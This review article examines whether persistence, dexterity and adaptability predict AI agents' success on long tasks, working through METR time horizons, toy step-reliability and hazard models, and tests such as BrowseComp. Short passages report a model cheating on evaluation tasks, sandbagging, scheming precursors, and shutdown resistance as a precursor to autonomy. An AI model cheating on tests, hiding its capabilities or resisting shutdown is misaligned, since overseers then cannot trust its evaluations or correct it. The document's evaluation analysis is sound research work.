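# Persistence, dexterity and adaptability as building blocks of long-horizon autonomy in AI agents

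## The hypothesis and why evaluators want it to be true

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model receives a goal, takes an action with a tool (it opens a file, runs a program or searches the web), receives the result and takes the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying after an error. Developers want agents to finish long-horizon tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program or running a set of experiments, which need many dependent actions before anyone can judge success. Some researchers think that the ability to do this without help depends on simpler skills, such as persistence (keeping at the goal), dexterity (handling tools precisely) and adaptability (changing course in response to feedback). If they are right, evaluators could use short, cheap tests of these skills instead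 of long, expensive tests of whole tasks.

Any score an agent earns depends on both the model and the harness. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) write the system being tested as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent acts, and U the user or institution that assigns the task. They point to SWE-agent, a programming harness whose designers expanded what a model could do by giving it new commands for navigating and editing code, without changing the model. The same caution applies to skills, because a harness rule that restarts the model whenever it stops early will make almost any model look persistent.

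### The time horizon and its ceiling

The usual yardstick for long tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed to rank tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them and to find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI, in *METR Time Horizons*, describes the procedure: METR runs each model about eight times on each task, has people do the same tasks against the clock, and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, such a curve has the form

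$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. An 80% horizon follows from the same curve, at h · 4^(−1/β), so with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR reports both in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. All of these lengths are in human time. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for ten hours, and Zhu and Cai add that it does not mean anyone can safely leave the agent alone for ten hours either.

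In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. By early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

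METR needed the longer tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that a suite must contain both tasks an agent can do and tasks it cannot in order to bracket the agent's ability, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks were more often guessed than measured. METR could not time a 16-hour task in its human trials because, according to the blog emptysqua.re, people who had not finished after eight hours counted as failures and only successful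 attempts entered the average.

The estimates also change when METR changes its methods, even for the same models. When METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR called none of these figures robust. The speed of progress seems more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human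 times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's task suite also differs from ordinary work. Citing METR's own account of its limits, Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that most of the original tasks have automatic scoring, no other agents and little punishment for mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with records of real work inside two AI companies. He puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the particular code may be up to ten times faster. The rest is a problem for using a short test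 to predict performance on "long tasks", because the test could track the benchmark closely and still predict performance on real work poorly.

### What a long evaluation costs

Long tasks are expensive to build, to run and to compare with people. METR allowed up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs for each run when it tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The models started from an already highly optimised version of the contest code. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

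Human effort was even harder to measure. Volunteers had been improving the code since May 2024, and no one could time that work afterward, so METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

When an agent fails a long task, the score does not show why. A long task draws on many skills at once, and an agent that misread the goal in its second action gets the same zero as an agent that made one typing error in its three hundredth. Sorting tasks by length helps only a little. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own researchers use agents, reports estimated success rates for October of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight. The estimates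 varied much more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring jobs may also be shorter, which could explain some of the difference, but a difference that large is a good reason to look for something besides length.

### Precursors as early warning

Governments and safety researchers have another reason to measure simpler skills. They want to know about a dangerous capability before any model has it, but a test of the full capability can detect it only once a model does.

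Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, made this case in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They complained that developers shared information too late and that laws did not require it sooner. Companies typically published their test results when they released a model, and the EU's AI Act gave a developer up to two weeks to notify the Commission after a model met the threshold for high-impact capabilities. Pistillo and Stix proposed breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities". They took the idea from event-tree analysis in nuclear safety, where engineers trace how an accident would unfold one event at a time. A precursory capability is a "but for" skill, meaning that the larger action is impossible without it. Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs to pick locks, which takes precision and a knowledge of mechanisms,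 and all of this requires the ability to see the vault and hold a tool.

They then arrange the precursors in zones that lead up to a red line, and want developers to report each one to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests detect it. Their example is scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They point out that a system cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can first reason that other people can affect it. A few weeks later, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) took up the idea and called on standards bodies to agree on a common list of precursory capabilities, which could serve as "penultimate redlines".

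Pistillo and Stix offer a metaphor and an illustrative table, but no measurements. If lock-picking is a true "but for" skill, a thief who lacks it cannot rob the vault, but having it does not mean that someone is close to robbing one. Thieves also have substitutes for lock-picking, such as explosives or a guard who takes bribes. The same may be true of agents. An agent that gets half its edits wrong can still finish the job if it keeps trying and its mistakes have no lasting consequences, which is roughly the situation in a benchmark that seldom penalizes errors. Where persistence can make up for poor dexterity, dexterity is not strictly necessary, and a low dexterity score is less reassuring than the word "precursor" suggests.

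### Four claims in one

Evaluators want tests that are both cheaper and earlier. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues pursue both aims in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They hypothesise that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are "upstream of robust autonomous performance on long-horizon tasks". They wrote programs that generate short proxy tests of these skills and used the scores to predict results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. The early correlations were encouraging.

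"Upstream" is a convenient word, and it covers at least four claims.

*Distinctness* is the claim that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are separate traits. If it is true, some agents should be strong in persistence and weak in dexterity, and two different tests of persistence should rank agents similarly. If one broad ability underlies every score, the three names all refer to that ability.

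*Necessity* is the causal claim that weakening one of an agent's skills, while leaving everything else unchanged, should lower its success on the long task. It would undermine this claim if other skills could make up for the weakened one, or if a harness supplied that skill in software.

*Order* means that models pass the short test some useful time before they can finish the long task. This could easily turn out false even for a skill that is distinct and necessary, because training a model on long tasks may produce both the skill and long-task success within the same few weeks.

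*Prediction*, the most practical of the four, means that scores on the short tests should forecast results on the long task, including for models that weren't used to fit the forecast. It is also the easiest to satisfy for the wrong reason. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so over a few generations scores on chess puzzles might track scores on software repair fairly well. An ability can also meet the other three conditions and still fail to predict results. Eyesight is distinct, necessary and early for the thief, who has to see the vault, but it is useless for ranking burglars because almost all of them can see.

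Different people need different claims to be true. A laboratory that only wants to save money needs just prediction, and the cause of the correlation doesn't matter as long as the correlation lasts. An early-warning scheme of the kind Pistillo and Stix describe needs necessity and order. An engineer who wants to know what to fix in a failing agent needs distinctness and necessity, but not prediction or order. Strong correlations between short and long tests, such as those Brown and colleagues report, bear directly on prediction and only weakly on the other claims.

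### Three skills and one billing fault

Testing the hypothesis requires working definitions of its three terms. Persistence is continuing to work towards the goal until the agent has reached it or shown that it can't be reached. Dexterity is carrying out individual actions with tools correctly and precisely. Adaptability is changing approach when feedback shows that the rules or the situation have changed, or that an earlier belief was wrong.

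Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a billing program that charges some customers twice. The agent has to reproduce the fault, find the cause, change the code and run the tests. An agent that lacks persistence finds the cause and makes a sensible change, but reports the job as finished when only seven of the nine failing tests pass. An agent that lacks dexterity has the right plan, but its search-and-replace command, meant for a single function, also alters four other files that use the same name. An agent that lacks adaptability starts from the idea that the payment form sends each order twice, and keeps rewriting the form although the logs show that the form sends the order once and the server repeats it.

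Real failures are harder to classify than these. The third agent, still rewriting the form after forty attempts, would score very well on any measure of persistence that counts actions. The first agent might have had a good reason to stop, if the last two tests depended on a server it had no permission to access. An agent that edits clumsily may quit after six failed edits, which will look like a lack of persistence in its log even though the problem was poor dexterity. Designers of single-skill tests therefore try to simplify a task until only one skill can determine the outcome.

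The three skills are also not a complete list. Kwa and colleagues, as Zhu and Cai summarise them, attribute the growth of the time horizon partly to greater reliability, adaptation to mistakes, reasoning and tool use. Adaptation to mistakes is close to adaptability, and tool use is close to dexterity. Reasoning is missing from the three, yet it is the obvious candidate for a broad ability that would raise all the other scores. Brown and colleagues do allow for other precursors, since they write of precursors "including" these three.

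Other authors use the same words for other things. Zhu and Cai distinguish five things that can be called persistence: the context of a conversation, the memory of past episodes, a task record from which work can resume, a learned skill, and authority that outlasts the session. All five concern what survives over time, and the harness often provides them. An agent could have all five and still stop at seven tests out of nine. In safety reports, persistence can mean a system's ability to keep operating when people try to stop it. The two vocabularies come close in the companies' early lists of precursors to autonomy, which Pistillo and Stix collected. Anthropic's list included resistance to shutdown, and OpenAI's included "adaptation to humans trying to shut it down". An agent can be very persistent in the working sense without being persistent in the safety sense, if it works on the billing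 fault to the end but halts as soon as someone tells it to.

Even in the working sense, a low score can reflect a model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, or its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. The agent that stopped at seven tests may have been unable to solve the other two, or it may tend to stop early. Rerunning it with one more line in the prompt ("continue until all nine tests pass") is a crude way to find out. Dexterity is less open to this doubt, since no instruction will do much for a model that cannot write a valid edit. Propensities can swamp a measurement of capability. The range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol came only from how METR might score the model's tendency to cheat. For early warning, the main danger is underestimating capability. Not seeing a "but for" skill is reassuring only if the model lacks it, and failing to display the skill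 is weak evidence of that. Pistillo and Stix's own table of precursors to scheming includes lying about capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Splitting a long task into skills is easily confused with splitting it into stages. A stage is a part of the task with its own check of success. In the billing job, reproducing the fault is one stage and getting the tests to pass is another, and every stage calls for some persistence, some dexterity and some adaptability. OpenAI's figures for monitoring runs, launching runs and writing code are closer to stage scores than to skill scores, because they show where agents fail but not why. Stages are much easier to score, since the task usually comes with the checks, but success at reproducing a billing fault is weak evidence about anything outside billing software. A skill score is supposed to apply to other tasks as well. If persistence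 is a real trait, an agent that shows it on the billing program should also show it on a chemistry experiment.

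## What mathematical models of long tasks imply

The simplest mathematical model of a long task is a chain of n steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, the agent finishes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives a 50% horizon, counted in steps instead of human time:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

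An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the formula behind these figures in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and use it to warn against reading too much into short tests. A single-step benchmark would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks like stalled progress, even though the agent could finish tasks ten times as long. Improvements at lower accuracy add far fewer steps. Going from 80% to 89% lengthens the horizon only from about three steps to six.

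When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain METR's exponential trend. Error rates typically fall as a power of training compute, which has grown exponentially, so the error rate shrinks by a constant factor each year and the horizon grows by the same factor.

Sinha and colleagues offer the derivation only as an illustration, and they state its two assumptions: step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and the agent never corrects a mistake. The second fits agents badly, because an agent sees the result of each action and can try again.

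### Three skills in one formula

A toy model can add repair and stopping to the chain. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let p stand for dexterity, the chance that the agent carries out a step correctly. Let c stand for adaptability, the share of its errors that the agent notices and repairs. Let s stand for a lack of persistence, the chance at each step that the agent stops although the job is unfinished. An error that the agent doesn't repair ends the run. The chance v of surviving one step is then

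$$v = [1 - (1-p)(1-c)](1-s)$$

and the horizon is ln 0.5/ln v.

Take p = 0.99, c = 0.5 and s = 0.01. The agent makes an error on one step in a hundred and repairs half of its errors, so at each step errors end about one run in 200. Stopping early ends one in 100. The horizon is about 46 steps, and improving different skills has very different effects on it:

| Change | p | c | s | 50% horizon (steps) |
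|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 46 |
| Better repair | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 63 |
| Fewer errors | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 66 |
| Less stopping | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 115 |
| Fewer errors and less stopping | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 462 |

For small rates the horizon is about 0.69/[(1 − p)(1 − c) + s], so it depends most on the larger term in the denominator, which here is s. Even if this agent never made an error, its horizon would be only 69 steps, because it would still quit on one step in a hundred.

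This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict long-task results by adding up skill scores. Raising p by 0.009 and cutting s by 0.009 count equally in a simple sum, but the first adds 20 steps and the second adds 69. Fitting the weights to data doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of p depends on s. Once s has fallen to 0.001, the same improvement in p adds 347 steps instead of 20. An evaluator who fitted the weights on agents that tend to quit would badly undervalue dexterity in agents that don't.

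In the formula, p and c appear only in the product (1 − p)(1 − c), the chance that a step goes wrong and isn't repaired. An agent that errs on one step in ten and repairs 95% of its errors therefore has the same horizon as one that errs on one step in a hundred and repairs half. This makes it slightly too simple to say that the weakest skill sets the limit. In this model, good repair can compensate for frequent errors, but neither repair nor dexterity can compensate for a tendency to quit.

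Repair can also do damage. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a related formula for an agent that checks each step:

$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1-p)\,c\,r$$

Here c is the chance of catching an error and r the chance of fixing it once caught, so the toy model's c corresponds to Dastidar's c times r. The new terms are f, the chance of flagging a correct step, and b, the chance that the needless "correction" breaks it. Suppose p is 0.99 and the agent repairs half its errors, but it also flags one in twenty correct steps and breaks one in five of those it flags. Its horizon is then 46 steps, compared with 69 with no checking. False alarms can do more damage to a dexterous agent, because more of its steps are correct to begin with. Dastidar measured a catch rate of about 20% and a fix rate of about 75% on 400 spreadsheet tasks, with no observed harm from false alarms.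 Those rates would put the toy model's c at about 0.15, but they are per task, not per step, and come from a company's evaluation of its own product.

Some of this repair belongs to the harness. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) analyses a harness that checks each step with accuracy α and allows up to k attempts. Each attempt triggers another with probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α, because the checker can reject good work as well as bad. The chance that the step ends in a true success is

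$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}$$

With 85% step success, five attempts and a checker that is right 90% of the time, p* is about 98%. The horizon rises from about four steps to 35 with no change to the AI model.

An evaluator can't measure the three skills separately from whole-task results alone. Recording only whether the agent finishes tasks of various lengths gives one number, v. In the example, v is about 0.985, which fits equally well with an agent that has the three skill levels listed above and an agent with 98.5% step accuracy that never repairs anything and never stops early.

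### A half-life for agents

METR's data record how many minutes a person needs for a task, not how many steps it has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, carried the argument over from steps to minutes. His model borrows the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis: the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent has not failed yet. If the hazard is the same for every minute of human time, success falls exponentially with task length,

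$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where T₅₀ is METR's 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, and doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a later version of METR's paper, reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, although one might expect reliable performance to improve more slowly. A constant hazard explains the similar rates, because it makes every horizon a fixed fraction of the half-life, so all of them double together. Ord's model also predicts that the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time would therefore be 99% reliable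 only on tasks of less than a minute.

The data fit a constant hazard only roughly. Under that model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. However, Kwa and colleagues put 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% ones, all below his prediction. Human results departed further from the model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the human curve might mix people of different ability.

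In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant; below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and were about 0.37 for people. Progress had come almost entirely from changes in λ, which shifts the whole curve, while κ hardly changed over the years. Ord warned that estimates of horizons at very high reliability remained guesses. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve, and the data do not strongly favour either.

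A falling hazard could mean that agents adapt during a task, so that one which has survived the first hour has learned something useful for the second. But the same curve can arise when no agent adapts. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks in a test suite and ten hours on the other half. It would succeed on 74% of the ten-minute tasks, 47% of the one-hour tasks and 44% of the two-hour tasks. The curve flattens because nearly all the longer tasks the agent completes come from the half with the ten-hour half-life, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

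Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic horizon curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with rates that differ from task to task. The slope is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is the range Kwa and colleagues report. Zhao also fitted a Weibull curve to simulated tasks with constant hazards and unequal difficulty, and got a κ of 0.53, even lower than the typical agent's.

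Zhao's remedy is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard changes during a task, the single task with the same chance of success as those two runs is longer than two hours when the hazard falls and shorter when it rises. In METR's public data, Zhao found no AI model whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely in the range indicating a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older data release, the intervals from runs launched at different times all indicated a rising hazard. The newer release is less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals indicating a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people.

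These results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, notably that repeated runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Even a clear rise could mean either that errors pile up within a run or that longer tasks are harder per minute. Separating the two requires the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite does not have. For now, the chart does not support the claim that agents become either more or less reliable as they work through a task.

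### Steps of unequal difficulty

In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, took a more flexible approach. He began with three patterns in METR's results. One was the matching growth of the 50% and 80% horizons. The other two were in the residuals, the differences between the observed success rates and those predicted by METR's logistic fit. Residuals rose and fell together within certain groups of AI models and within certain groups of tasks, so something besides task length and a model's overall strength was affecting the results.

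Ududec divides a task into n necessary steps, but he doesn't assume that they are independent or equally hard. He writes πᵢ for the chance of doing step i well enough, given that the agent did the earlier steps well enough. The chance of success is the product of these, which he rewrites as

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln \pi_i\right)$$

−ln πᵢ is the step's surprisal. It is zero for a step that is certain to succeed and grows as success becomes less likely. If every step has the same surprisal, the formula reduces to pⁿ. Ududec instead assumes that the running total of surprisal grows roughly as a power of task length, plus noise that grows more slowly. He also adds effects for each AI model and each task.

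When the total is exactly a power of length, the curve is again a Weibull, where κ is the power. If better models lower the total but leave the power unchanged, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays fixed, which would explain why the two grow at the same rate. An 80% horizon that is a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon corresponds to a power of about 0.8 to 0.6.

With the new fit, the pattern across AI models disappeared but the pattern across tasks remained. Ududec did not know why, but the remaining pattern could come from how METR assembled its suite, which contains families of similar tasks.

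Task results should cluster in this leftover pattern if some tasks mainly demand persistence and others mainly demand precise tool use. They would also cluster if some tasks were about cybersecurity and others about data analysis. The pattern across AI models offers less support for separate skills, because Ududec removed it without giving models separate scores for persistence, dexterity or adaptability, so that part of the fit did not need them. He presented this as early work in a short talk, and it cannot settle much.

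### Where the assumptions break down

A good fit to pⁿ does not show that errors are independent. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older AI models on four kinds of synthetic task and found that geometric decay, the shape pⁿ predicts, fitted best in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. But in the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from a mean step reliability of 0.61, although 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. The 42% is probably an average of many curves with different reliabilities, which falls much more slowly than a single curve with the average reliability.

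Dependence can help an agent as well as hurt it. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps overall, but half its runs have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2%. It will finish 62% of 69-step tasks instead of 50%, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway. On the harmful side, Sinha and colleagues found that AI models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. This effect makes no difference in the basic model, where the first error ends the run, but it matters a great deal when agents can repair their errors, because a repaired error may stay in the conversation and make the next step less reliable. Evaluators can check for dependence more directly by comparing success on separate stages with success on the whole task.

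The assumption of constant difficulty also fits the data poorly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Difficulty for AI models hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. On Ord's original model, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should complete 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute ones. If difficulty hardly rises over that range, the real gap is much smaller, and going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

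Repeated runs give a deeper reason to doubt that agents fail through random slips. Zhao reports figures from Nguyen and Fithian showing that when METR ran an agent several times on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. With independent runs, an agent with a 50% chance on a task would produce eight identical results less than 1% of the time. Many tasks seem to be either within an agent's reach or beyond it. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* says a task might take a person a long time because it is hard or because it has many steps. Unanimous failure suggests that the task is hard, which favours general ability over the toy model's small skills as an explanation. But a lack of persistence could also be the cause, since an agent that always gives up when a test program runs slowly would fail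 every time.

The models also differ from real work in the effect of an error. If one step in a thousand contains a mistake that nobody can undo, the horizon cannot exceed 693 steps, however good the agent is at everything else. But a commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's chart, objects that software and science aren't chains of steps, and compares them to adding things to a house. A builder who hangs a door badly can rehang it. When errors can be fixed like this, most of them take up time but don't end the run.

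It is hard to establish how often agents repair their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found none in which a response removed the underlying error. But they studied only failures, and runs in which the agent fixed everything would mostly have succeeded, so their study can't be used to estimate c. They also point out that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. In the toy model, an agent with a 1% chance of stopping at each step has an 82% chance of lasting 20 steps and a 45% chance of lasting 80.

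Dexterity and persistence could be linked even more closely. Suppose the agent stops mainly because its edits keep failing, so that s always equals its error rate, 1 − p. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 then also cuts s to 0.001, and the horizon grows from 46 steps to 462 instead of 66. The figure of 66 is correct only if the agent's edits can improve without changing how often it gives up. This is an assumption of the toy model, which has a separate parameter for each skill, so the model's results can't be evidence that the skills are separable.

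## Tests built to isolate one skill

The toy model gives persistence, dexterity and adaptability a letter each, but a test designer has to separate them through the choice of task.

### Persistence

Psychologists test persistence by making effort less and less rewarding. In a progressive-ratio task, the reward stays the same size, but each one takes more work to earn than the last, perhaps 10 key presses, then 20, then 40. The score is the point at which the participant gives up. In the anagram persistence test, participants try to make words from sets of letters, some of which can't form a word, and the score is how long they keep trying.

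Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, describe both tests and built agent versions of the idea in a simulated world of blocks. In one of these, a program draws a block's height at random between 5 and 10 cm and asks the agent to estimate it. Every measurement contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height, and the agent may measure as often as it likes. For a block of height h, the average of n measurements has a typical error of

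$$\frac{0.1\,h}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For an 8 cm block, the error is 8 mm after one measurement, 4 mm after four and 2 mm after sixteen. Halving the error takes four times as many measurements, so each additional measurement reduces it by less, as in the human task. The score is the number of measurements.

A language model can also get stuck issuing the same command over and over, which looks like persistence on this test. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which removes most loops but would also remove an agent that was still deliberately taking measurements at that point. The number of measurements also depends on the agent's statistical judgement. Unless the instructions state how accurate the estimate must be, an agent that stops after four measurements may simply consider 4 mm accurate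 enough.

The Falling Tower test measures how an agent responds to setbacks. The agent has to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapses at a height the experimenters chose in advance, and the agent can then rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding counts as persistence. But an agent could reasonably take the collapse as evidence that the blocks won't hold, and its decision to give up might earn credit on a test of adaptability.

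OpenAI's BrowseComp is much closer to real work. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are on the web but hard to find. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) explains how people wrote them. The writer picks a person, place or thing, chooses several facts that together fit nothing else, and asks the agent to identify it. A made-up question might ask for a bridge that flooded twice in the 1930s, was designed by someone who also wrote a cookbook, and appears in a film by a director born on an island. Each fact is easy to check once the agent has found the bridge but is little help in finding it. The question writers confirmed that another person could not answer within ten minutes and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent failed. The agent searches, then gives a short answer and its confidence as a percentage. An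 AI model compares the answer with the correct one.

Most of the systems that OpenAI first tested on BrowseComp scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50% with a lot of computing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI has since released a successor to Astra, GPT-6.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The September scores are so high and so close together that BrowseComp is no longer much use for telling which of the best agents is the most persistent.

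BrowseComp tests more than persistence. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes the benchmark's questions as requiring "persistent browsing", while *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, says web search requires persistence, adaptability and the filtering of contradictory information all at once. The search engine also matters. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, kept 830 of the questions, and gave the same models two search tools, one that matches keywords and one that matches by meaning.

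| Model | Accuracy, keyword search | Searches per question | Accuracy, search by meaning | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 10.4 | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 11.2 | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 25.9 | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 70.1% | 21.7 |

Models that search more tend to give more correct answers, as we would expect if persistence matters. But the better search tool raised every model's accuracy by 14 to 21 points while the number of searches fell. GPT-4.1 made slightly fewer searches and more than doubled its score, without any change to the model.

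The confidence ratings help to explain why some models stop early. With keyword search, GPT-4.1's stated confidence missed its actual accuracy by an average of 69 percentage points. Because the model was right only 15% of the time, that error must be mostly overconfidence. It probably stopped after ten searches because it mistook a wrong answer for the right one. Claude Opus 4 did about as many searches, but its confidence was off by only 22 points, so its average stated confidence can't have been above about 38%. It stopped anyway, which looks much more like a lack of persistence. A test that counted searches would score the two models nearly the same.

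### Stopping when the goal is impossible

A persistent agent should also stop once it has shown that the goal can't be reached. BrowseComp doesn't test this because every question has an answer, so an agent loses no points for never giving up. The human anagram test does include impossible items, but it counts extra time on them as a sign of persistence. That scoring makes some sense for volunteers in a laboratory, but it would reward an agent for spending a weekend and several thousand dollars on a goal it could have ruled out in an hour.

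One way to test persistence is to mix possible and impossible tasks. Let H be the share of possible tasks on which the agent works until it succeeds or its budget runs out, and F the share of impossible tasks on which it uses up its budget. The score H − F is zero for an agent that never stops (1 − 1) and for one that quits at once (0 − 0), so an agent has to tell the two kinds of task apart to score well.

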